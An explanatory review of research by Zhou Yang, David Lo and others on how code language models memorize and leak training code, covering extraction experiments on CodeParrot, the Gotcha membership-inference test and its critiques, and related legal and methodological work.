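# David Lo and Zhou Yang's work on memorization and membership leakage in code models

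## What the group studied and the concepts needed to follow it

A code model is a language model trained on source code to complete or generate programs. GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code while a developer types, runs on such models. Their training data comes largely from public repositories on sites such as GitHub, which contain licence conditions, mistakes and forgotten passwords as well as working code. Starting in 2023, Zhou Yang and David Lo of Singapore Management University, with co-authors there and at universities in Denmark, South Korea and Britain, studied how trained models leak parts of that data.

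A developer with code on GitHub might ask whether a code model repeats their code and whether it was trained on that code. Researchers call the repetition memorization. They try to answer the second question with membership inference, which means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. An example that was in the data is a member, and one that was not is a non-member.

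*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) states that extracting a text from a model implies that the text was in the training data, but membership does not imply that anyone can extract it. The first implication has exceptions, because a model can also produce a string it never saw. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model that adds two numbers correctly without having seen that sum before. Similarly, a model can produce short, ordinary code without having seen a particular program that contains it, since thousands of programmers write the same loop.

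Models often fail to reproduce code they were trained on. In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025) sampled 1,000 Java snippets from the training data of StarCoder2, an open family of code models. They gave the largest version the opening of each snippet and checked whether it continued with the next 50 tokens (the words, word fragments and symbols that a model reads and writes). It did for 54.9% of the snippets. These were easy cases, because every snippet had more than three duplicates in the training data. Morris and colleagues, who trained their own models, report a more extreme case, in which a membership test scored 0.97 on a model from which they could extract nothing. So a developer who prompts a model for a file and gets something else back learns very little about whether that file was in the training set.

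### The papers and their authors

Yang, Zhao and colleagues took up the first question in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, which they posted in August 2023 and presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE) in Lisbon in April 2024. They generated text from CodeParrot, an open Python model, then searched its training data for exact copies and found tens of thousands.

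In October 2023 the same seven authors posted a paper on the second question, *Gotcha! This Model Uses My Code!* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). They built a membership test for models that complete Java code, and in their main experiment it identified 95% of the members. The journal version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in December 2024 (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024).

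Yang did this work as a doctoral student under Lo, who holds a chair in computer science at Singapore Management University and co-directs its research centre for intelligent software engineering. Yang finished his doctorate in December 2024, according to his profile at Amii, a Canadian AI institute, and moved to the University of Alberta in September 2025. By then the two were also working on a remedy. *Scrub It Out!* (Chu, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presented CodeEraser, a method for making an already trained model stop reproducing chosen secrets. Yang and Lo are two of the paper's ten authors, but researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in Wuhan led the work.

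Both 2023 papers adapt older ideas to code. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016), Shokri, Stronati and colleagues introduced the question of whether a given record was in a classifier's training data. They trained a second model to recognise how a classifier behaves on data it was trained on. Their classifiers included one built on hospital discharge records. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues sampled text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and recovered around 600 memorized passages, some containing phone numbers.

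### Three harms

Yang and colleagues cite three kinds of harm as reasons to study memorization and illustrate each with CodeParrot output from their experiments. They masked the identifying details and avoided prompts designed to elicit secrets.

The first example is a function named `read` that matches, word for word, a function in a public repository under the Apache License 2.0, which permits reuse on certain conditions. The suggested code appears without the licence, so a developer who accepts the suggestion may break those conditions without knowing they exist.

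The next example is a function that looks up a user in a database. It pastes whatever the user typed directly into the query, after `SELECT * FROM users WHERE id =`. Someone who types `0 OR 1=1` instead of a number can turn a request for one record into a request for all of them. This flaw, called SQL injection, is among the best-known security holes. The example is less closely tied to memorization than the other two, because a model that had only learned the insecure pattern from many sources would write equally dangerous queries without copying any of them.

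The last example is a block of settings for a network device, with a public IP address, a username and a password written into the code, followed by the line that opens the connection. Anyone who receives this output could try the login. The group also worries that a user who ignores these credentials may still keep the layout and fill in their own password, even though writing a password into code is poor practice in itself.

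Membership inference can do harm in a different way. In the Gotcha paper, Yang and colleagues describe an attacker who learns that a piece of vulnerable code was in the training set, and then looks for the same weakness in software written with the model's help. They also note that developers who never agreed to let anyone train on their code could use a reliable membership test as an audit to find out who did.

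### How a code model writes

Given some text, called the prompt, a code model computes a score for every token that could come next. It converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model is trained on next-token prediction, which means it is adjusted to assign high probability to the token that actually came next in the training data. Copying is always a risk because this training rewards the model for continuing a training file exactly as it was written.

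Developers usually train code models in two stages: pre-training on a very large corpus, then fine-tuning on a smaller, chosen dataset. "Training data" means something different in each of the two 2023 papers. In the memorization study, it is the corpus on which CodeParrot's makers trained the model from scratch, about 5 million Python files (a count that includes a validation set). The Gotcha paper mainly studies CodeGPT, which was pre-trained on about 1.6 million Java methods and which the group then fine-tuned on 12,934 further files. The group tested for membership in this much smaller fine-tuning set.

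How the model picks each token also affects what leaks. In top-k sampling, it keeps the k most probable tokens and draws one at random, weighted by probability. If three candidates have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and k is 2, the model drops the third and picks the first two with probabilities 0.625 and 0.375. The same prompt can therefore give different outputs on different runs, so someone looking for memorized code can send it repeatedly. The model also divides its scores by a setting called temperature before converting them to probabilities. At temperature 1, two tokens with scores 2 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. At temperature 2, they get about 0.73 and 0.27, so unlikely tokens turn up more often.

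Beam search, which CodeGPT uses by default, looks for the most probable sequence as a whole. It keeps several partial sequences, extends each one, and retains the most probable results. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and token B has 0.4, but the best continuation after A has probability 0.5 and the best after B has 0.9. A model that always took the most likely next token would choose A and produce a pair with probability 0.30. Beam search with two beams would find the pair starting with B, which has probability 0.36. Beam search involves no randomness, so the same prompt gives the same output every time.

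### What counts as the same code

To say that a model has copied code, a researcher needs a rule for when two pieces of code are the same. Software engineers call similar fragments clones and usually sort them into four types. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul (2025) set out the common definitions in *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection*, and the table adds an illustration based on the line `total = price * count`.

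| Clone type | What may differ | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Whitespace, layout and comments | The same line with a comment after it |
| Type-2 | Also names and literal values | `sum = cost * n` |
| Type-3 | Also whole statements, added, changed or removed | The same line, then one that rounds the result |
| Type-4 | The code itself; only the function is the same | A loop that adds the price `count` times |

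Researchers have never fully agreed on these definitions, as Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul point out. In the memorization study, for example, Yang and colleagues count only Type-1 clones and define them more strictly than the table does, requiring comments, whitespace and formatting to match as well. The constraints of programming languages lead unrelated authors to write similar code, so they consider a verbatim match stronger evidence of copying than a loose one. A copied function with one variable renamed therefore does not count, though it may matter just as much to a developer worried about a licence.

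### Perplexity and the scoring of a membership test

Both 2023 papers use perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5 to the three tokens of a text, the average of their natural logarithms is about −0.924. The perplexity is e raised to the negative of that average, or about 2.52. This means the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens each time. If it assigned every token a probability of 0.9, the perplexity would be 1.11.

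Models tend to predict text from their training data better than new text, so low perplexity is a hint of membership, but not proof. A standard licence header has low perplexity for any model trained on a few thousand copies of it, whether or not the particular file containing it was in the training data.

A membership test turns such hints into a score for each file and flags the files that score above a cut-off. For example, suppose five members score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five non-members score 0.65, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. A cut-off of 0.5 flags four of the five members, a true positive rate of 0.8, and one of the five non-members, a false positive rate of 0.2. The Gotcha paper calls these two rates the attacker's "power" and "error".

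Moving the cut-off changes both rates together, so researchers also report the AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on the cut-off. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The ten files make 25 such pairs, and the member has the higher score in 22 of them, so the AUC is 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect test would give 1.

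None of these figures reflects how rare members are among the files tested. If the same test were run on 1,000 non-members and only ten members, both rates and the AUC would stay the same, but the test would flag about 200 non-members by mistake along with about eight members.

### Why small, open models

The group studied CodeParrot because its training data was public and just small enough to search for clones. The model also came in two sizes, with 1.5 billion and 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Both were trained on the same data, so the group could isolate the effect of size. Codex, the OpenAI model then behind Copilot, and ChatGPT were the more obvious choices in 2023, but OpenAI had not released their training data, so the group could not have checked its results against it. Attempts to extract the data might also have broken the terms of use. Among open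 models, Meta's InCoder came with a description of its data sources but not the exact dataset, and SantaCoder's 3 terabytes of training data were too much to search for clones.

In *CodexLeaks*, Niu, Mirza and colleagues (2023) instead tested Codex itself. They didn't have its training data, so they searched GitHub for the personal details that the model produced, and people then judged the matches. About 8% of their prompts led to a leak by this standard. When a search found nothing, they could not tell whether the model had made the details up or the owner had since deleted the page.

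Researchers can resolve that doubt for CodeParrot and CodeGPT by checking the training data. However, the models are weak. CodeParrot's first attempt was correct 3.8% of the time on HumanEval, OpenAI's set of programming problems, and Yang and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to other models.

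## Measuring how much training code a model reproduces

Yang and colleagues count a string s as memorized by a model f if s appears in the training data D and some prompt p makes the model output it (s ∈ D and s ∈ f(p)). The string must also be fairly long, because any Python model will eventually write something as short as `a = 1`. Nobody can try every prompt, so an experiment can find only some of the strings that meet this definition.

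### Prompting the model and searching for copies

The group used four methods to generate outputs of up to 512 tokens, 20,000 with each method. The simplest was to give CodeParrot only the token that marks the start of a text. Its output then tends to begin with a licence, as Python files do.

A variant, which Carlini and colleagues used on GPT-2, starts at temperature 20 and lowers it by one after each token until it reaches 1. At temperature 20, two tokens with scores 2 and 0 have probabilities of about 0.52 and 0.48, so the first few tokens are close to random. This makes the outputs diverge before the model starts producing coherent text.

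The other two methods prompt the model with code. In one, the group took function headers from files outside the training data and had the model complete them, much as a developer would. In the other, a two-step method, they prompted the model with the snippets that the start-token outputs had copied most often. These were mainly licences, so the model usually had to write what comes after a licence.

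Yang and colleagues searched for copies with Simian, a clone detector that by default reports identical passages of at least six lines. Carlini and colleagues had matched GPT-2's outputs more loosely, by shared three-word sequences. Yang's group rejected this method for code because unrelated programs share many short sequences, such as `for i in range`. Unlike some other tools, Simian could also process the unfinished fragments that models often produce. The group split the training data into 53 chunks and searched them in parallel, which took an hour per 20,000 outputs on a 48-core machine.

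### What CodeParrot reproduced

The 1.5-billion-parameter CodeParrot, prompted with only the start token, produced 40,125 distinct snippets that Simian also found in the training data. On average, about 57% of its outputs contained at least one such snippet, compared with about 43% for the 110-million-parameter version.

The group then drew 381 of the 40,125 snippets at random, enough to estimate a share to within five percentage points at 95% confidence. Two authors sorted them without fixing the categories in advance, and a senior author settled disagreements. They reported three categories and 14 subcategories, although their results list only 13 subcategories. They did the same for 381 snippets from each of the other methods.

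| Label | Start token only | Falling temperature | Function header | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation, total | 277 | 333 | 315 | 247 |
| Licences and copyright notices | 216 | 288 | 222 | 150 |
| Code logic, total | 239 | 100 | 304 | 330 |
| Import statements | 129 | 80 | 112 | 211 |
| Method calls | 25 | 4 | 60 | 30 |
| Exception handling | 9 | 4 | 32 | 11 |

Yang and colleagues report that 277 of the 381 start-token snippets contained documentation and 239 contained code logic. These counts are better read as upper limits, because each is the sum of its subcategories and a snippet can have several labels. For example, a snippet with both an import and a class definition would count twice under code logic.

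More than half of the code-logic labels in the start-token sample are import statements, the lines at the top of a Python file that load other modules. The group write that function headers brought out the most code logic, but the two-step method has the higher total, 330 against 304. Imports explain the discrepancy, since function headers lead by 192 to 119 when imports are excluded. So when the model copies in a setting like a developer's editor, more of what it copies comes from the working parts of programs. Each sample contains only snippets that had already matched, so we can't tell from them whether the model copies more often in that setting.

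Sampling with a falling temperature produced mostly licences, whereas Carlini and colleagues had found that it helped bring out less trivial passages in ordinary text. Yang and colleagues suggest that code logic is harder to memorize, so a random start disrupts the model's recall of logic but not of licences.

The group also scanned the 20,000 start-token outputs with detect-secrets, an open-source tool that looks for passwords and keys. After removing local IP addresses and emails containing the word "example", they found 914 email addresses, 25 IP addresses and 25 keys that exactly matched the training data. They print one piece of code with its private key masked and warn that such a key might expose financial accounts. But that code is from a test for Bitcoin software that starts from an empty chain of transactions, so the key may protect nothing.

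### What raises the count

The group repeated the start-token experiment, varying the number and length of the outputs. The table shows how many distinct copied snippets they found for some of the settings they tried.

| Model | Outputs | 256 tokens each | 512 tokens each | 1,024 tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million parameters | 5,000 | 6,666 | 9,080 | 14,031 |
| | 10,000 | 10,627 | 14,655 | 22,243 |
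| | 20,000 | 16,966 | 23,574 | 35,363 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 5,000 | 9,785 | 14,645 | 22,570 |
| | 10,000 | 16,062 | 24,345 | 37,448 |
| | 20,000 | 26,420 | 40,125 | 61,787 |

The larger model, which has nearly 14 times as many parameters as the small one, copies more in every setting. With 20,000 outputs of 512 tokens, it yields 1.7 times as many copied snippets. Its longest copy was 60 lines, compared with 45 for the small model.

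Yang and colleagues also list output length as a factor, but the table suggests that length matters mainly because longer outputs contain more text. For a fixed total of about 5.1 million tokens, generating more, shorter outputs yields slightly more snippets. The larger model produces 22,570 snippets in 5,000 long outputs, 24,345 in 10,000 medium ones and 26,420 in 20,000 short ones.

The group found the most distinct snippets when k, the number of candidate tokens from which the model draws, was 10. They found fewer at k = 5 because the model repeats itself. The count also fell at 20 and 40, as the outputs became less similar to the training data.

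To test whether CodeParrot would eventually stop producing new copied snippets, the group had it generate 10 million outputs of 512 tokens each. These contained more than 8 million distinct copied snippets. Each further batch of 200,000 outputs added new ones, but the number added declined over the run. The whole run averaged about 0.8 distinct snippets per output, compared with 2 in the first experiment.

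Snippets that occur often in the training data also occur often in the model's outputs. The rank correlation between the two frequencies is 0.804, where 1 would mean identical rankings. CodeParrot's makers had already deleted files that were duplicates apart from whitespace, so the remaining repetition was between files that differed in more than whitespace, such as those from thousands of projects that share a licence header. The correlation covers only snippets that the model produced at least once, so it is weak evidence about the risk to a function that appears in only one repository.

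### Spotting copies without the training data

Outsiders usually cannot search a model's training data, so the group tested whether any of four scores that Carlini and colleagues had used would rank copied outputs at the top.

Ranking outputs by perplexity alone is the simplest method, but it tends to put licences at the top. To move them down, the group divided the logarithm of the large model's perplexity by the logarithm of the small model's and ranked low ratios first. If a licence has perplexity 1.05 under the large model and 1.06 under the small one, the ratio is about 0.84. A rarer function that only the large model has memorized might have perplexities of 1.5 and 3, which gives a ratio of about 0.37 and a higher rank.

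Another score divides the logarithm of perplexity by the size of the output after compression with zlib, a standard compression program. This is meant to rank repetitive text lower, because such text compresses to a very small size. The last score averages perplexity over every run of six consecutive lines, in case a copied passage sits among original code.

For each score, the group checked how many of the 100 top-ranked outputs contained copied code.

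| Score | Large model, 256 tokens | Large model, 512 tokens | Small model, 256 tokens | Small model, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Large-to-small ratio | 100 | 79 | 97 | 98 |
| Perplexity and zlib | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Six-line average | 74 | 24 | 86 | 36 |

Yang and colleagues summarize the first three rows as "over 97%", which is wrong for the large model at 512 tokens, where perplexity found 92 and the ratio 79. These figures should be compared with the 57% and 43% of all outputs that contained copied code. At 512 tokens, the six-line average did worse than picking outputs at random.

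A high hit rate can also be of little use if the copies are mostly licence text. When the group read the small model's top outputs at 256 tokens, every copy that perplexity or the zlib score had found was licence text. Compression cannot filter out licences, probably because a licence repeats across files but has little repetition within it, and zlib compresses only one output at a time. The large-to-small ratio did somewhat better, with code logic in 12% of its copies.

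The group also tested two stronger models, Meta's InCoder (6 billion parameters) and StarCoder (15.5 billion), the predecessor of StarCoder2. They generated 20,000 outputs from each, took the top 100 by that ratio, and searched GitHub by hand for every line. Of these 100, 81 of InCoder's outputs and 75 of StarCoder's contained more than six lines that exist on GitHub. About 90% of InCoder's matches and 65% of StarCoder's involved code logic, a far higher share than for CodeParrot.

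Those 81 and 75 outputs are the most suspicious of 20,000, so they can't be used to estimate how often either model copies. A search match also doesn't show that the file was in the training data. Someone may have uploaded it after the model's makers collected their data, or the makers may have filtered it out. A failed search is equally inconclusive, as it was for Niu and colleagues with Codex.

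### The missing baseline

Even when a model's output matches its actual training data, the match doesn't show that the model wrote the code because it had seen it. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that contains a passage and asks the model to repeat it. Models do this equally well whether or not they trained on the passage, so success is no evidence of memorization. The definition that Yang and colleagues use would still count the repeated training passages as memorized, because it allows any prompt.

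Cooper and colleagues propose comparing a passage with controls, which are similar passages from outside the training data. A researcher runs the same procedure on the controls and calls the passage memorized only if its probability exceeds that of nearly all of them. With 5,000 controls and a tolerance of one false alarm in a thousand, for example, its probability has to exceed the fifth-highest among the controls.

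They tried this on OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training cutoff. Given 50 tokens of a passage, the model produced the next 10 tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. The rate for the newer passages was 1.84%, which they attribute to predictability. About 24% of the apparent memorization was therefore what one would expect from any model that predicts English well. For continuations of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the one match behind the 0.04% was text the model had trained on.

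Yang and colleagues ran no comparison of this kind, and how much that matters depends on what the model copied. Their threshold is six lines, which can be very short. `import os`, `import re`, `import sys` and three more like them come to perhaps twenty tokens, and many programmers list them alphabetically, so a model could easily write that block without having memorized any file that contains it. The objection therefore applies most to import statements, the largest group under code logic in the start-token sample.

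The 25 keys are the least likely to match by chance. A model has practically no chance of producing a long random string it hasn't memorized, so an exact match needs no control. Email addresses are less certain, because a model can sometimes build a real one from a name and a company's domain. A model that outputs the Apache licence header has surely memorized it, since general knowledge of English isn't enough to produce it, but the match doesn't show which file it came from.

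Yang and colleagues could have run a rough control using the Python files that CodeParrot's makers had set aside for validation. They could have counted the six-line snippets in the model's output that occur in those files but not in the training data. After adjusting for the sizes of the validation and training sets, they would have learned how often the model writes real code it wasn't trained on.

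Cooper and colleagues also show how much memorized text sampling can miss. By their test, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would come out word for word within 100,000 attempts per passage. They use the term "extractable memorization" only for text that passes the matched comparison and that a fixed procedure will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of attempts. Some of CodeParrot's snippets would probably also fail the second condition, because a snippet with a 1 in 20,000 chance of appearing in any one output has only a 63% chance of appearing in a new batch of 20,000.

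### Copies that share no text

Exact matching also misses code that does the same thing but is written differently (the Type-4 clones in the earlier table). In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much leaks this way. They took functions of 10 to 50 lines from the training data of four open models and used a language model to select those with logic an owner might want to protect, such as business rules, which left up to 5,000 functions per dataset. They then gave the models each function's header and the code before it.

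An AI coding agent compared the behaviour of the original function and the model's version by running both on about ten inputs. Meeus and colleagues counted a function as functionally memorized if the two versions behaved identically on at least 80% of the inputs but their text overlapped little. They also required that a reference model, usually a checkpoint from before the training stage in question, failed the same test. In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. OLMo-3-32B reproduced this logic in completely restructured code that matched the original on 80% of the inputs, while the reference model's version matched on none.

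By this measure, the models had functionally memorized between 0.3% and 3.4% of the selected functions, depending on the model and programming language. Near-verbatim copies, identified using a similar reference check, made up 0.3% to 1.0%. For OLMo-3-32B, a text comparison missed 92% of the functions that the behaviour test flagged. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge that the reference models are imperfect controls, because the later training may also have improved the target model's general programming ability. Still, an audit that looks only for identical text will miss much of this leakage.

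Frequency also matters here, measured by how many functions in the training data have nearly the same meaning. The Python functions that OLMo-3-32B reproduced only in behaviour had 83 of these near-duplicates on average, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce.

These percentages don't show that newer models leak far less than CodeParrot, because its 57% measures something different. The 57% is the share of outputs in which any six lines match something in the training data. Meeus and colleagues report the share of training functions, chosen to exclude boilerplate, that the model reproduced when given their opening lines. A model that began every output with the same licence and then wrote only original code would score 100% on the first measure and could score zero on the second.

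### What a verbatim match means for a licence

A verbatim match can support a copyright claim, but the missing licence text adds less to that claim than many developers hoped. Programmers alleged that Copilot had reproduced their code "essentially verbatim" without its copyright notices and licence terms. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026), writing for a US federal appeals court on 16 September, held that this did not break the statute against removing such information, because Copilot creates new works that never contained it. The ruling did not affect two breach-of-contract claims, and whether the defendants honoured the licences was still before the district court, according to the head of the Open Source Initiative, interviewed by Vaughan-Nichols (2026) in *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers*.

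Lemley and Cooper (2026) point out in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that ordinary copyright infringement is a separate matter and does not require an identical copy. They add that US courts have not yet decided whether a model that has memorized a work is itself a copy of it.

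## Testing whether a piece of code was in the training data

Yang and colleagues built a membership test called Gotcha. They train a classifier to recognise how a model completes code from its own training data, then apply the classifier to the completions of the model under test, called the victim model. The test doesn't require the victim model to reproduce a file.

### How Gotcha works

The tester must be able to prompt the victim model and read its completions, but doesn't need to see its parameters. The tester must also know part of the victim's training data and have comparable files that the victim never trained on. Yang and colleagues think a tester could realistically know some of the training data, because companies train largely on public code.

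Gotcha splits each example into an opening, which serves as the prompt, and the code that actually followed it, the true completion. In the main experiment, the victim model generated about six words and symbols after an opening of roughly 300.

1. The tester trains a surrogate model on the known part of the victim's training data.
2. The tester prompts the surrogate with the openings of those files and of an equal number of files that neither model trained on, and collects the completions. The tester chose the surrogate's training data, so every completion comes with a correct label, member or non-member.
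3. CodeBERT, an older model that represents code as numbers, processes the opening, the true completion and the surrogate's completion separately. It produces 768 numbers for each token. Gotcha averages them over the tokens, so each of the three texts becomes a list of 768 numbers, and joins the lists into one of 2,304.
4. A small neural network learns to predict the label from these 2,304 numbers. The same training also adjusts the three copies of CodeBERT.
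5. To test a new file, the tester prompts the victim with its opening and gives the classifier the victim's completion where the surrogate's used to be.

The classifier receives no data from the victim model until the last step, so Gotcha works only if the victim responds to its training files much as the surrogate model responds to its own. The test that Shokri and colleagues designed in 2016 relies on the same assumption.

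### Results on fine-tuned models

In the main experiment, the victim was CodeGPT fine-tuned on 12,934 Java files, and the tester knew 20% of them, or about 2,600. The surrogate also started as CodeGPT. On files the classifier had not seen, half of which were in the victim's training data, Gotcha had a true positive rate of 0.95, a false positive rate of 0.10 and an AUC of 0.98. Yang and colleagues compared it with perplexity, two related scores, and classifiers that other researchers had designed for translation systems. None of these had an AUC above 0.58. When the group fine-tuned five other open models on the same Java data, Gotcha's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.95.

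They then removed one ingredient at a time.

| What the classifier sees | True positive rate | False positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening, true completion, model's output | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Opening, model's output | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| True completion, model's output | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Opening, true completion | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.60 |

The group ran this comparison to show that every component helps, but the bottom row also helps test whether members and non-members simply look different, for instance because they come from different kinds of project. That version doesn't receive the model's output, so it can only classify a file by its own text. It should have done well if members and non-members looked different, so its AUC of 0.60 suggests that they mostly look alike. The result supports this inference only partly, because the version still flagged 65% of members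 and 27% of non-members, so the text alone must carry some information.

When the classifier sees only the true completion and the model's output, it barely beats the older methods. This is surprising, because one would expect it to work by checking whether the model got the completion right. Yang and colleagues also found that the victim model's perplexity was lower on files Gotcha judged correctly than on those it misjudged, averaging 9.2 against 27.1, but they rate this difference as small. The distance between the output and the true completion hardly differed between the two groups. It therefore remains unclear what the classifier detects.

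### What changes the result

The group tested 240 combinations of six victim models, one to five epochs of fine-tuning (passes over the training data), four surrogates, and 10% or 20% of the data known to the tester. They calculated how much of the variation in the true positive rate each factor explained. The choice of surrogate explained 43%, and its interaction with the share of known data explained another 54%. The interaction means that the effect of knowing more data depends on the surrogate, as the results for CodeGPT show.

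| Surrogate | True positive rate, 10% and 20% known | False positive rate, 10% and 20% known | AUC, 10% and 20% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | 0.87, 0.95 | 0.23, 0.10 | 0.89, 0.98 |
| GPT-2 | 0.87, 0.77 | 0.20, 0.22 | 0.90, 0.84 |
| 12-layer Transformer | 0.63, 0.71 | 0.33, 0.12 | 0.70, 0.84 |
| LSTM (an older type of network) | 0.74, 0.91 | 0.32, 0.41 | 0.77, 0.81 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that a tester does better when they know more about the victim model's design and data. The results for the CodeGPT surrogate, which shares the victim's design and pre-training data, fit that conclusion. GPT-2, which shares only the design, was as good a surrogate as CodeGPT when the tester knew 10% of the data, but it did worse when the tester knew more.

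The number of epochs explained 0.04% of the variation. In a separate test on CodeGPT, the group varied the fine-tuning from one epoch to ten, and Gotcha's precision and recall had standard deviations below 0.0005, which is about one file in a test set of this size. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Gotcha detects memorization, because a model should complete a file more faithfully after ten passes than after one. Yang and colleagues note that earlier work on image classifiers found a higher risk with more epochs, and suggest that large models completing code behave differently. It's also possible that the classifier responds to something other than memorization. The signal it uses depends heavily on beam search, since the AUC falls to 0.59 when the victim model samples its tokens instead.

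### A rerun on a larger model

In *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried Gotcha on Code Llama 7B, a much larger model from Meta. They fine-tuned the model on programming problems from two public collections, APPS and HumanEval, and again let the tester see 20% of the training data. Gotcha's AUC was 0.56 on APPS and 0.58 on HumanEval. On APPS, it flagged 36% of the members and 40% of the non-members.

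Jiang and colleagues blame the small amount of known data, which leaves the surrogate overfitted and unlike the victim. They used the same share as the original experiment, but a fifth of the training set was only 1,000 programs for APPS and about 16 for HumanEval. They also fine-tuned Code Llama with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. And they were testing Gotcha as a rival to their own method, so they had less reason to tune it. The rerun means that an AUC of 0.98 can't be assumed on a different model without checking, but it doesn't refute the CodeGPT result.

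Their own method, AdvPrompt-MIA, needs no surrogate. It alters the opening in 11 ways that don't change what the program does, such as renaming a variable or inserting a loop that never runs. The idea is that a model's completions stay much the same if it has memorized the code, but shift with each alteration if the code is new. A classifier learns to tell the two cases apart using 27 measures of how close each completion stays to the true one and how the perplexity changes.

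On the same fine-tuned Code Llama, AdvPrompt-MIA had an AUC of 0.95 on APPS and 0.97 on HumanEval. Jiang and colleagues split HumanEval at random into members and non-members, so a difference in the kind of code is unlikely to explain the 0.97, although HumanEval is small. The method still relies on known members, and its AUC on APPS was 0.79 when 5% of the training data was known instead of 20%.

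### What a flagged file proves

Gotcha's rates come from a test set in which half the files were members, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real collections are often less balanced. The table applies those rates to sets of 1,000 files containing different numbers of members, assuming that Gotcha performs on a developer's files as it did on CodeGPT.

| Members among 1,000 files | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Share of flagged files that are members |
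|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| 10 | 9 or 10 | 99 | 9% |

A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms, but the group does not report how many members Gotcha would still identify if it flagged only one non-member in a thousand.

A developer can get stronger evidence by testing a whole repository, because companies tend to collect whole repositories. Out of 200 files, Gotcha should flag about 20 if the model trained on none of them and about 190 if it trained on all of them. A count of 190 is convincing only if the false positive rate really is 10% for this developer's code and this model.

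The false positive rate that matters for a membership test is how often it would flag a piece of code if the company had trained the same model without that code. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody outside the company can establish this rate for a commercial model. Measuring it would mean retraining the model many times, with a training set and a procedure that outsiders don't know. Researchers usually measure how often the test flags other files that the model can't have seen, such as files written after its training ended. But newer files use newer libraries and deal with different subjects, so a model may find them less familiar for reasons other than their absence from the training data.

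Publishing something also changes what other people put online. Zhang and colleagues imagine a model that trained on no text from the Harry Potter books. It would still assign the name "Harry Potter" a higher probability than an invented alternative, because its training data included reviews and fan sites. Similarly, a model might have learned a popular function from tutorials and other people's projects without training on its author's repository.

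Their objection applies to Gotcha's 10% error rate. They accept that researchers can measure error rates on a model they fine-tuned themselves, but such rates hold only for that model, data and files.

A developer would therefore need a different kind of evidence before accusing anyone. One option that Zhang and colleagues consider sound is a canary, a random string that the developer hides in their work before publishing it. Suppose the developer draws the string at random from 1,000 candidates and later finds that the model gives it a higher probability than any of the other 999. If the model had never seen the string, the chance of that would be 1 in 1,000. In general, an unseen string has at most a k/N chance of ranking among the top k of N candidates. The developer doesn't need to know what else is in the training data, but does need the model's probabilities, which many services don't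 provide.

The canary also has to remain in the data after preprocessing. The Java files in the Gotcha experiment came from a dataset whose makers had deleted all comments and emptied every string longer than 15 characters, which would have removed a canary in either place.

A developer who planted nothing can still try to extract their code from the model. If a short prompt leads the model to write a long, unpredictable passage from the developer's file, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, for the same reason that the 25 keys in CodeParrot's output were. Zhang and colleagues still see a use for membership tests, as a filter for choosing which passages to check. A flag from Gotcha would then be a reason to investigate.

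*Analyzing Code Provenance in LLMs for Programming Education* (Maity, Belbachir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a membership test for flagging homework that students may have had a model write. Its non-members are altered versions of member code. Some alterations deliberately break the program's logic, and others rewrite it in another language, so a test could tell the two groups apart without detecting membership. Even a correct flag would only mean that the model had trained on similar code, which a student could have written or found online without using a model.

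### Code from pre-training

The Gotcha experiments tested only for membership in the fine-tuning data. A developer with public code on GitHub is more likely to ask whether it was used in pre-training. Pre-training leaves fainter traces of each example because the corpora are far larger and the model usually sees each example only once.

*Does Your Neural Code Completion Model Use My Code?* (Wan, Wan and colleagues, 2024) presents CodeMI, a test that records how high the correct next token ranks among the model's guesses. It uses ranks because coding assistants often show users a ranked list without probabilities. For a fine-tuned CodeGPT, CodeMI correctly judged whether a file was in the training data 73.0% of the time. For the pre-training data of two larger models, CodeGen and StarCoder, its best results were 53.5% and 58.2%, where guessing would give 50%. Wan and colleagues think these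 models predict all code so well that training files no longer stand out.

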